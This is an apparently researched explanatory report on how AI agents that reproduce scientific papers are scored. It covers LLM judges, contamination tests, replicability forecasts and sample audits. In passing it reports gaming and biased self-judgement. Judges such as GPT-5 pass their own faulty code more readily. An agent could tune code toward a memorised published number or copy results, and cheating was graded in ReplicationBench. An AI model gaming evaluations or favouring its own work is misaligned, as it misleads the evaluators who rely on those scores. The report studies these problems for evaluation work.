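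Durrett, a computer scientist, reports what his colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, thought of a few of the flags on papers he knew. One paper reported that its simulations of galaxies agreed with observations. Claude flagged this claim on the grounds that the agreement depended on mixing different calibrations, which are ways of converting measurements of light into chemical composition. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. The proposed correction relied too heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain.

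Torrey saw only a few flags, and not a random sample, so we can't estimate from his comments what share of the 872 were wrong. His comments do show that a flag can sound convincing to an outsider and still be mistaken. Experts could spot such mistakes quickly, according to Durrett, but someone still had to find the right expert for each paper.

False alarms matter more when grave errors are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a grave error, the same rate as in Refine's sample. A system that detects 99% of these errors will flag 99 of the 100 papers. If it also wrongly flags 20% of the other 900, that adds 180 papers, and only 35% of its warnings will be right. For 90% of its warnings to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than 11 of the 900, or about 1.2%.

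## How much does the score depend on the judge?

The judge can change an AI system's score for the same work by several percentage points, and sometimes its rank. A program that compares numbers is cheap to run and consistent, but it can check only a small part of a paper. A language model with a rubric can also grade code and explanations, but it makes mistakes and may give its own output higher scores. Human experts cost much more and often disagree with each other.

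### What a program misses

A program works well as a judge when the answer is one number in a known form, but it is less reliable when a correct answer comes in an unexpected form. Suppose an agent multiplies the satisfaction scores in the invented paper by ten to put them on a 100-point scale. Its coefficient is then 1.8 instead of 0.18. If the agent measures dissatisfaction on the original scale, the coefficient is −0.18. Both answers express the published finding, but a program would reject them under any reasonable tolerance.

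Two numbers can also match even though they measure different things. Salunkhe and colleagues guard against this by recording the dataset and settings behind each target number. Their instructions rule out, for example, comparing an average over 19 benchmarks with a run on ImageNet, a single image dataset.

Many findings are patterns rather than single numbers. A figure might show that one method learns faster at first and then levels off. One requirement in PaperBench is that removing a certain component lowers a method's score in every setting tested. A programmer could write a check for each such claim, but would have to write new checks for every paper.

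A program that only compares performance can't detect whether an agent used the paper's method. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) measures the performance gap between the agent's code and the authors' code, and treats code that doesn't run as having zero performance. An agent that reached the same performance with a different method would get full marks. Such a score is good enough if the user only wants a working tool, but it is weak evidence that the published method works.

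*PAPERBENCHX* divides the work. Programs check file formats, units, numerical consistency and tolerances, and a language model grades the requirements that need scientific interpretation.

### How PaperBench grades a paper

PaperBench relies on a language model for all its grading. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had selected for special presentation in 2024. They excluded papers that needed several machines, human participants or closed models. They had to contact 42 authors to find one per paper who would help write the rubric. Each rubric took several weeks to finish.

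Each rubric's tree of requirements branches until an expert who knows the paper could check each final requirement, called a leaf, in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, from 69 for the shortest to 1,963 for the longest. Each leaf belongs to one of three kinds:

- **Code:** the agent's source code appears to implement something correctly.
- **Execution:** a particular step ran when the evaluators started the agent's script on a fresh machine.
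- **Result:** the output of that run agrees with a result in the paper.

Only 566 of the leaves, about 7%, concern results. Their share of the score can be larger, because the weights reflect how much each requirement matters to the paper.

Starace and colleagues considered using only result leaves, since reproducing a paper means matching its results. They added the other two kinds so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

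### Credit for code that produced no result

The table shows a more detailed rubric for the invented paper, along with two agents' work. Agent A wrote all the code correctly, but its script stopped because a library was missing. Agent B skipped the table of averages. It calculated the regression coefficient and standard error from a summary of how the variables vary together, which is mathematically equivalent to the usual method, and both matched the published numbers.

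| Requirement | Kind | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-cleaning code follows the paper | Code | 10% | met | met |
| Code fits the regression to the individual responses | Code | 30% | met | disputed |
| Code produces the table of averages | Code | 20% | met | not met |
| The regression runs to the end | Execution | 15% | not met | met |
| The coefficient is 0.18 | Result | 15% | not met | met |
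| The standard error is 0.06 | Result | 10% | not met | met |

Agent A scores 60% without producing any results. Agent B produces both results, but its score depends on the judge. It gets 50%, less than Agent A, if the judge reads the second requirement literally, and 80% if the judge accepts an equivalent method.

The first PaperBench scores came mostly from code. In the table below, OpenAI's o1 ran in a scaffold that prevented it from stopping early, and the human row covers only three of the papers.

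| | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1 | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Best human attempts | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

o1 got almost a quarter of the available credit without matching results. Code probably accounted for more than nine tenths of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as well, because its other two scores were so low that they could have added only about one point.

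The people were current or former doctoral students in machine learning, and they could use AI assistants. After 48 hours they scored 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1 on the same three papers. The comparison favours the people, because their figure is for the best of three attempts at each paper and o1's is an average. But even the best human attempts earned less than a tenth of the credit for results, so a low score for results doesn't necessarily mean an agent is incompetent.

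These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports scores between 31.8% and 40.1% for newer agents on three PaperBench papers. Its scores aren't comparable with the original ones because it tested whether agents can work for a requested length of time, from five minutes to 3.3 hours on these tasks.

A cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code leaves and never runs the code. o1 scored 43.4% on it. o1's Code-Dev scores on individual papers correlated only weakly (0.48) with its scores on the full benchmark, so a Code-Dev score is a poor substitute for a full one.

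### Testing the judge against people

PaperBench's judge grades one leaf at a time. If the agent's submission has too many files to read at once, the judge ranks them and reads only the top ten. For result leaves, it reads text files such as tables of numbers, so an agent that saved a result only as an image of a graph would probably get no credit for it.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues collected partial reproductions of five papers, graded every leaf by hand and treated those grades as correct. They then used the F1 score to measure how well several language models matched them. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the judge's passes that were correct and recall is the share of met requirements that the judge passed. A perfect judge scores 1.

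| Judge | Code | Execution | Results | Overall | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge, which was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the price. The paper estimates that paying an expert to grade a submission would cost about $1,200.

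The judge was most accurate on results and least accurate on code. A judge can compare two numbers fairly easily, but often can't be sure that code is correct without running it. The agents earned nearly all their credit on code, so the judge's overall F1 of 0.83 overstates how reliable the first scores were.

Later studies have used different judges for the same benchmark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) grades Code-Dev submissions with o3-mini, while *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in Starace and colleagues' test. If two such studies report different scores, part of the difference could come from the judges.

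### How judging errors shrink differences

Random mistakes by a judge don't simply cancel out. They pull high scores down and low scores up. Let *t* be the share of requirements that an agent really met, *s* the share of met requirements that the judge passes, and *f* the share of unmet requirements that it passes by mistake. The expected score is:

observed score = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Suppose a judge passes 85% of requirements that were met and 15% of those that weren't. An agent that met 30% of the requirements would score 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70, or 36%. One that met 60% would score 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 57%. The judge's errors shrink the difference between the agents from 30 percentage points to 21.

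The judge's errors multiply every difference in true scores by s − f, which is 0.70 here. An agent that did nothing right would score 15%, and a perfect one would score 85%. Grading more requirements would make these figures more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

In Starace and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human grades 63% of the time and o3-mini 83% of the time. If each judge were equally accurate on met and unmet requirements, a 30-point difference between two agents' scores would shrink to about 8 points with GPT-4o-mini and about 20 with o3-mini. Researchers using the weaker judge could easily conclude that two quite different agents were about equally good.

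Judging errors matter even more when a benchmark has a pass mark, such as PaperBenchX's 90%. If a judge wrongly failed 15% of items at random, a perfect submission to a task with 38 equally weighted items would pass only about 16% of the time. If the judge wrongly failed 5%, the submission would pass about 88% of the time. PaperBenchX's programs should make fewer mistakes on the items they check, but judging errors could still partly explain the benchmark's low pass rates.

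Evaluators can undo the shrinkage with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which also applies to irreproducible papers. For the first agent, (0.36 − 0.15)/0.70 gives the true rate of 30%. But they need to know s and f for that agent's work, and those rates can differ between agents.

### RuVerBench: newer judges on long transcripts

The models in Starace and colleagues' test are now old. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 newer ones on a benchmark called RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items contains an AI system's output, one requirement and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. About two thirds of the outputs are research reports. The rest are transcripts of coding agents at work, which are about seven times as long on average.

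Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. Random guessing scores 50%. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, and the best judge of coding transcripts, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Several other judges scored below 75% on the transcripts.

The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f, which equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1. A true difference of 30 points would appear as about 24 at 89.4% balanced accuracy and as 15 at 75%. Checking a reproduction is probably more like judging the coding transcripts than the reports, since the evidence is spread over many files and steps.

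Two independent groups of people also labelled every item, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues rechecked the disagreements to produce the final labels. Measured against those labels, the two groups averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on transcripts, almost the same as the best models. But on transcripts one group scored 94.8% and the other 86.2%, so GPT-5.4 did better than one group and worse than the other. The comparison also favours people, because the final labels came from the two groups' verdicts.

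The judges made two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence. In one case, an agent was supposed to read any file before editing it. Gemini passed the agent even though it didn't read a file it had just created before editing it. At other times, judges added requirements of their own. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right safeguard, because the answer didn't explicitly call the safeguard necessary.

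GPT-5.4 tended to be strict on coding transcripts, while Gemini and Claude were more lenient. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more lenient and Claude was the strict one. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a judge that is strict or lenient on one task will be so on every task.

These results may overstate how well judging works in practice. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, but real rubrics may still contain such requirements. A requirement that the agent implement the method "as described in the paper" is hard to judge if the description is incomplete.

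### Repeating a grade and changing the judge

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces errors when the judge is usually right. If each verdict has an 80% chance of being correct, the majority of three independent verdicts is correct about 90% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the majority is correct only 22% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

Peng and colleagues found that taking more votes from a judge can raise or lower its accuracy. On coding transcripts, taking five votes instead of one improved five of six judges by 0.3 to 4.3 points, and further votes made little difference for most of them. But the balanced accuracy of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell by 3.6 points with nine votes. On the one-fifth of items it usually got wrong, its accuracy dropped from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine, so a judge's consistent answers may still be wrong.

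Combining different models should help more, because they make different mistakes. On average, only 16% of the errors on reports and 21% of those on transcripts overlapped among GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7.

Small changes in procedure can matter as much as the choice of model. Telling judges to be strict about coding transcripts lowered one judge's accuracy by 9.2 points and raised another's by 11.8. Every judge tested also became less accurate when checking four or five coding requirements in a single request, often by more than ten points. Evaluators might be tempted to group requirements this way to save money, because a PaperBench judge otherwise has to reread the paper for every leaf requirement.

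When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko changed PaperBench's judge from o3 to GPT-6 Luna, the two models agreed on 97% of leaves. That is reassuring, but it comes from only two submissions, and judges can agree often just because most leaves are obvious failures. Two judges that each failed 95% of leaves at random would still agree on about 90% of them.

*ReFigBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its designers had GPT-5.4 grade all 10,000 outputs three times, then had a model from a different developer do the same. This lets them measure how much one judge's scores vary between runs and check whether the results depend on using GPT-5.4.

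### Judges that favour their own work

Judging errors that affect all agents equally shrink the differences between their scores but leave their expected order unchanged. The order can change if the judge is more lenient towards one agent. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models grade their own work, or that of related models, more leniently.

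In one experiment, judges read solutions to programming problems and decided whether each would pass a particular test, which the researchers had already run. GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failure in its own code as one in an unrelated model's code. Most of the other judges also favoured their own code, but by much smaller amounts. In a second experiment, on following simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of 12 judges clearly favoured their own responses.

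One plausible explanation for the programming result is that a model misreads a problem the same way when it writes the code and when it judges the code. Similarly, if an agent reproducing a paper misinterprets a vague sentence, a related judge may misinterpret it the same way and accept the wrong implementation.

A modest bias toward related models can reverse a close ranking. Suppose the judge that passes 85% of met requirements and 15% of unmet ones passes 22.5% of the unmet ones when a related model did the work. A related agent that met 50% of the requirements would score 53.8%. An unrelated agent that met 54% would score 52.8%, so the worse agent would rank first.

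The bias can be larger when the requirements are subjective. Pombal and colleagues found that it shifted scores on a medical advice benchmark by up to 10 points. In their instruction-following test, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Hiding who produced the work does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how models rank their own medical answers with how other models rank those same answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did. Concealing the source of each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so judges seem to favor the kind of answer they would write themselves, whether or not its source is shown.

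Favouritism by the judge is a possible problem for PaperBenchX. GPT-5.6-sol graded the interpretive requirements for all ten systems, including itself and GPT-6 Astra, both OpenAI models. The judge had experts' reference results and detailed criteria, which should limit favouritism, and there is no direct evidence that it favoured either model. But GPT-6 Astra finished just one task ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, so even a slight bias could have decided first place.

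### Human judges

Miske and colleagues report that analysts in SCORE's reproducibility study judged 83 of 134 papers (61.9%) to have been reproduced. The share was 52.6% under the precise numerical rule and 72.1% under the approximate one.

Switching between the two numerical rules therefore changed the score by 19.5 percentage points, more than replacing either rule with a person did. The comparison is approximate because the rules covered 145 papers, and the analysts also judged some claims that lacked suitable statistics for the rules. The analysts were judging their own work, so they may have tended to call it a success or, if they expected an exact match, a failure.

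Experts can also grade aspects of an attempt that an automatic score of the final answer doesn't show. For *ReplicationBench*, ten authors of astrophysics papers read agents' attempts to reproduce their work. They graded each agent's understanding of the task, its execution and whether it cheated. All three models scored higher for understanding than for execution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, averaged 4.3 out of 5 for understanding and 3.4 for execution.

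But experts also disagree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses rubrics to grade professional reasoning, two experts' verdicts matched with an F1 of 0.81. The better language-model judges matched the experts almost as closely, at 0.80, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

Graders disagree more when they can give partial marks. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between people and language-model judges was about 20 points lower when graders could choose "partial" as well as pass or fail. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) gives half credit for partly met requirements in its reproduction tasks. This recognises unfinished work, but it probably makes the score depend more on who grades it. PaperBench instead gives partial credit by splitting a large requirement into many small ones that each pass or fail.

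Graders disagree even more on open-ended work. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest human marks for the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The language-model judge's average mark was almost identical to the human average. But in one comparison with a single expert, a judge was good enough to replace a human reviewer only on solutions written by people, not on those written by language models. A judge that passes a test on human work may therefore be less reliable on the work of AI agents.

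A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one language model's scores for 1,600 news summaries with those from two groups of people. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random and apparently valued different things than the experts did. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is hard to interpret unless the evaluators also report who those humans were and what they graded.

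## How can recent papers be used when nobody has checked them?

Evaluators can test an AI system on unchecked papers if people check a random sample of them and use the result to correct the system's score. This lets evaluators use last month's papers, which a model is less likely to have seen in its training data, even though nobody knows which of their results are reproducible. People have had time to reproduce older papers, but a model may have been trained on those papers, or even on the reproduction reports.

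### Testing for contamination

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. An agent that has memorized the invented paper's coefficient of 0.18 could adjust its code until the code outputs that number, and would then look better at reproduction than it is.

The standard test compares a model's scores on papers published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A clear drop on the later papers suggests that memory helped with the earlier ones. The drop can be large when a remembered fact answers the question. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tested forecasts of real events, models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions settled before their cutoff.

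Tests on reproducing papers have found no such drop. Alizadeh and colleagues saw little difference between older and newer papers. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents on ten articles from the *Economic Journal*, five from before the models' August 2025 cutoff and five from after it. If anything, the agents did slightly better on the later articles. Kohler and colleagues add that a remembered result would be hard to exploit because the agent still has to write code that produces it, usually in a different language from the original.

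### What five or ten papers can show

A null result from so few papers rules out very little. As Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out, a test can find no evidence of contamination because the benchmark is clean or because the test is weak. They give an approximate formula for the smallest amount of contamination that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

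α = 2.486 / (e√m)

Here α is the share of the older papers that the model has seen, and e is how many standard deviations better it scores on a paper it has seen. The effective sample size, m, is half the number of papers in each group if the groups are equal in size. With five papers in each group and an e of 1, α comes to 157%, so the test would probably miss the contamination even if the model had seen all five older papers. With 200 papers in each group, the test could detect contamination if the model had seen about 25% of the older papers. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples, so these figures are only a rough guide.

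Adding papers helps more than asking more questions about each one, because a model that has memorized one result from a paper may have memorized the others too. Alizadeh and colleagues' benchmark has 221 tasks from only 54 papers.

The two groups of papers may also differ in ways unrelated to memory. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 did 1.6 percentage points better on the earlier periods, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. It warns that this interval doesn't bound the effect of contamination, because the periods also differed in other ways, such as the number of papers. In economics, authors often circulate working papers long before a journal publishes them, so a model may know the results of an article published after its training cutoff. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their comparison using preprint dates and got a similar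 result.

Some researchers have tried to make the comparison fairer. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, compares older and newer tasks of similar difficulty and finds no consistent advantage for the older ones. Others give the same questions to models with earlier and later training cutoffs, but the later models are usually also more capable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found a stable effect of exposure only on a benchmark where the exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

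The wording of the questions also matters. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 problems based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers. The eight models they tested scored about 2 points higher, on average, on papers from after their training cutoffs. But when the researchers blanked out words in papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in, the models scored 0.7 to 5.3 points lower on the later papers. A test can therefore find no drop even if the older papers were in the training data. This is partly reassuring for a benchmark, because having seen a paper inflates a score only if it helps with the task.

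An average can also hide a few badly affected papers. Muthupandiyan and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of 72 attempts to rebuild biological tools. It looked for details that the agents hadn't been given, and found clear signs that the agent had relied on memory in seven attempts and possible signs in another 17. Of these 24 attempts, 17 involved the same tool. Some of these may be false positives, since the signs were slightly more common when agents had the full paper and could have read the details there. Still, a search like this can identify which papers to remove.

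### Forecasting which claims will replicate

Evaluators could use new papers without waiting for anyone to check them if they could predict which ones were sound. SCORE tested human and machine forecasts against replications in new data. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* covers two projects that collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants completed surveys and traded assets whose value depended on the outcome of a replication, so the market price served as a forecast. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim, and the researchers combined the group members' estimates mathematically.

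The researchers could compare the forecasts with only 37 replications. Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%, though these figures depend somewhat on the method used to combine forecasts. With so few outcomes, each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, either method would rate the successful claim higher about 76% of the time.

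These results are similar to those of earlier prediction markets. *Predicting replicability* (Twardy, 2021) describes a study by Michael Gordon and colleagues that pooled 103 replications from four earlier market projects. The markets were 73% accurate, and surveys were slightly less accurate. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69, and concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

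SCORE's automated systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three, which used methods such as markets with automated traders. None could distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't.

Newer systems have improved on this. In 2025, the Center for Open Science started a public competition in which teams gave each claim a probability of replicating. The organisers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome set to 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for every claim scores 0.25. According to the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, none of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and eight of 15 did in the third. These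 counts use each team's best model, so a user who has to choose a model before the outcomes are known should expect somewhat worse results.

### Why a forecast can describe a set but not a paper

In the competition's third round, 61% of the claims with the highest forecasts replicated, compared with 29% of those with the lowest, so the forecasts contained some information. But an evaluator who labelled all the top-rated claims "replicable" would have been wrong about 39% of them, and most claims received less extreme forecasts than these.

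It is easier to forecast how many papers in a set will replicate than whether a particular paper will, because mistakes about individual papers mostly cancel out. If the forecasts for 200 papers average 55%, and claims with a given forecast do replicate at that rate, about 110 of the papers should replicate. The forecasts can also show whether a new set looks stronger or weaker than an old one.

However, averaging forecasts doesn't remove mistakes they all share. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* reports that people's average forecasts were about 10 percentage points above the actual replication rates. In the competition's third round, 46% of claims replicated, down from 55% in the second. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have relied too much on the earlier rates.

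Forecasts of replicability are also poorly suited to choosing papers for a benchmark that tests reproducibility. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, which combines SCORE's results, education had the highest replicability of any discipline (63%) but the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replicability (43%) and almost the highest reproducibility (70%). These estimates are imprecise, but an evaluator who chose papers using forecasts of replicability could easily favour the wrong ones. Even for replicability itself, the human and machine forecasts had a median correlation with outcomes of only 0.23.

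### Auditing a random sample

An audit measures the failure rate directly. Evaluators draw a random sample from the new papers, and people try to reproduce each one with the agent's materials and tolerance. The share they can't reproduce is an estimate of q, the share of irreproducible papers in the whole set. For a sample of n papers from a much larger set, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

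margin = 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

If the true rate is 26.5%, as in the SCORE-based example, auditing 50 papers gives a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Halving that to 6 points takes 200 papers, four times as many.

Evaluators can then use the estimate of q to correct the score on all the papers, including those nobody checked. For an honest system, the success rate on reproducible papers is a = S/(1 − q), where S is its score. The honest system in the earlier example scored 66%, which corresponds to a success rate of 90%. If an audit of 50 papers finds the true value of q, the success rate could still be anywhere from 77% to 100% within the margin of error. With 200 papers, the range narrows to 83–98%. If the system sometimes copies published results, evaluators also need to know how often it does so on irreproducible papers, and a 50-paper audit would include only about 13 of those.

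Evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by auditing only the papers on which the system failed. A published result is already known to be reproducible if the system's code computed it. In a set of 1,000 papers, the system in the example would fail on about 338. If people checked 50 of those at random and found 78% irreproducible, the estimated share of irreproducible papers in the whole set would again be 26.5%, but the margin would be only about 4 points. The range for the success rate would narrow to between 85% and 95%. This works only if the successes are genuine, so evaluators would also have to check at least a sample of them to confirm that the system's code really computes its answers.

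Forecasts can make an audit slightly more precise. If evaluators have a forecast for every paper, they can compare the forecasts with the outcomes in the audited sample and adjust the estimate for the rest. The adjustment multiplies the margin of error by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. A correlation of 0.23 would reduce a margin of 12.2 points only to 11.9, while one of 0.43 would reduce it to 11.0. The adjustment works even if the forecasts are too optimistic, because evaluators can measure that bias in the audited sample.

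The main cost is labour. Hardwicke and colleagues estimated a median of seven hours of active work per paper. At that rate, 50 checks would take 350 hours and 200 would take 1,400. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues estimated $365 per economics paper, which would put the cost at about $18,000 for 50 checks and $73,000 for 200. Difficult papers could cost much more.

Auditors also can't drop difficult papers, or the sample will no longer be random. The SCORE team selected papers at random for replication but couldn't attempt all of them. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, psychology made up 24% of the papers selected but 35% of those with completed replications. If auditors can't reach a verdict on some papers, they should report a range. With 11 irreproducible papers and 5 unresolved ones out of 50, for example, the failure rate is between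 22% and 32%, before adding the margin of sampling error.

### Do rates from older papers still apply?

Evaluators who use SCORE's failure rate instead of auditing recent papers may overestimate how many fail. SCORE's papers date from 2009 to 2018, and journals have since adopted stricter rules on sharing data and code. Abel Brodeur, who founded the Institute for Replication, told The New York Times (2026) that "people have cleaned up their mess," and the Center for Open Science acknowledges that newer papers may do better.

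The rules have probably helped mainly by making more papers testable, since SCORE's analysts did about as well on old papers as on new ones once they had the data. Replication in new data didn't clearly improve over the decade either. The Institute for Replication's recent studies can't settle the question because they cover selected journals and use different definitions of success.

Papers from 2026 may also contain new kinds of error. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* describes recent rapid growth in research written partly or entirely by AI, which hardly existed when SCORE's papers came out. Success rates from the social sciences also may not apply to other fields. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* cites an attempt to reproduce 30 of the most cited AI studies, in which the average success rate was 50%.

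Assuming the wrong irreproducibility rate can seriously distort a score. Suppose 15% of the papers in a new set are irreproducible and an honest agent reproduces 80% of the others, and so scores 68%. An evaluator who assumed SCORE's rate of 26.5% would calculate the agent's success rate on reproducible papers as 0.68/0.735, or 93%, instead of 80%.

### Packages that journals have checked

Some journals run a paper's code before publication, which gives evaluators papers that are both recent and checked. Kohler and colleagues used ten such papers for their cutoff test. The Institute for Replication hadn't examined them, but the *Economic Journal*'s data editors had confirmed that each package produced the results in the paper.

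This check doesn't guarantee that other people will get the same results. In the Institute for Replication's study of 110 papers, 15% of the results failed even though most of the journals employed a data editor. Data editors also don't test whether a paper's description is enough for re-implementation. A small audit would still be useful, but evaluators might need to check fewer papers because a lower failure rate gives a smaller margin of error. If q were 10%, auditing 50 papers would give a margin of about 8 points instead of 12.

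The papers are also a selected group. Journals that employ data editors are often prestigious, and many are in economics or political science. Their authors know that someone will run the code and may have to fix it before publication. An agent will probably do better on these replication packages than on those that other journals' authors leave in public archives.

Once a journal publishes a paper's package, developers can include it in the training data for their next models, so evaluators have to keep replacing the papers. They could avoid this by working with data editors to test agents after a paper is accepted, while its package is still private. The agents would have to run on systems that don't keep the data for training, and an earlier working paper could still reveal the results.

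## Does success at reproduction carry over to original research?

Little direct evidence shows that success at reproduction carries over to original research. Training a model to replicate figures made it better at replicating figures in other fields, but nobody has shown that such training improves original research. When agents attempted 15 open research problems in 2026, none of their 135 papers met all the conditions that scientists had set. In mathematics, however, AI systems solved major open problems in 2026, and software can check every step of a proof.

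### The case for and against

Falck and colleagues, who trained a model on replication, argue that replication and original research need the same skills. A paper leaves out much of the work behind it, so anyone who rebuilds an experiment has to guess what is missing, test the guess and try again if it fails. They also have to debug code and decide which experiments are worth their limited time. Many human researchers start out by replicating other people's results. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a post by Inherent, the company that built the model, adds that papers describe what worked and leave out the negative results that came first. Whoever replicates a paper has to repeat some of those failures.

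The argument against transfer is that a reproduction comes with a question, a method and a known target. The invented paper on evening classes already specifies a comparison of job satisfaction with the number of classes, and a correct analysis gives 0.18. Suppose someone instead asks an agent whether the classes make people happier or whether happier people sign up for them. The agent needs a design that separates the two explanations, such as comparing employees who won and lost a lottery for places. It has no published coefficient to check its answer against, and it also has to decide when the work is finished and whether the result matters.

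Whether success at reproduction carries over to original research may depend on the test. Running a paper's existing code, as in CORE-Bench, mostly takes debugging, so a high score there should be weak evidence of research ability. Re-implementing a method from its description, as in PaperBench, requires more of the decisions that an original study involves.

### What evidence would settle it

The easiest evidence to collect is a correlation. Evaluators could give many systems both kinds of test and see whether the same systems do well on each. But stronger models tend to be better at almost everything, so a high correlation wouldn't show that reproduction and original research share any particular skill. A partial correlation adjusts for this. It estimates how closely two scores, x and y, go together among systems with the same general ability, z:

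r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose success at reproduction and success at original research have a correlation of 0.80 across systems, and each has a correlation of 0.90 with general ability. The partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is (0.80 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05. A reproduction test would then add almost nothing to a general test as a predictor of original research. Any estimate of these correlations would also be imprecise, because few systems take the same tests. With nine systems, an observed correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.11 to 0.90.

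A correlation between scores on reproduction and on original research may be enough for someone who only wants to choose the better of two systems. A developer who trains a model on reproduction should also care why the scores correlate, because the training could raise the reproduction score without improving anything else. The developer could check by training one copy of a model on reproduction and comparing its original research with that of a copy that didn't get the training.

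Evaluators could also have an agent reproduce a paper and then extend it, as Schwartz and colleagues' workflow did in economics. If the agent gets the published result but fails at the extension, it lacks something that the reproduction didn't test.

### Training a model to replicate figures

Falck and colleagues came closest to the training experiment. They made Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and on AI for science. For each task, they removed a results figure from a paper and had an agent run experiments to recreate it. The agent had an hour and one seventh of a graphics processor. Many original experiments were too large for that, so the agent often had to design a smaller one that still tested the paper's claim.

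Their model, Faraday, began as Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Faraday plans the work and can delegate the coding to GPT-5.5, a far larger model. Faraday was trained on 242 machine-learning tasks, making eight attempts at a time, and the training reinforced the behaviour in its better attempts.

A language-model judge decided which attempts were better. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure. GPT-5.5 then inspected the agent's files, and could rerun its code, before comparing the result with the original. It scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on five qualities: resemblance to the figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the experiment, use of the computing budget, and honesty.

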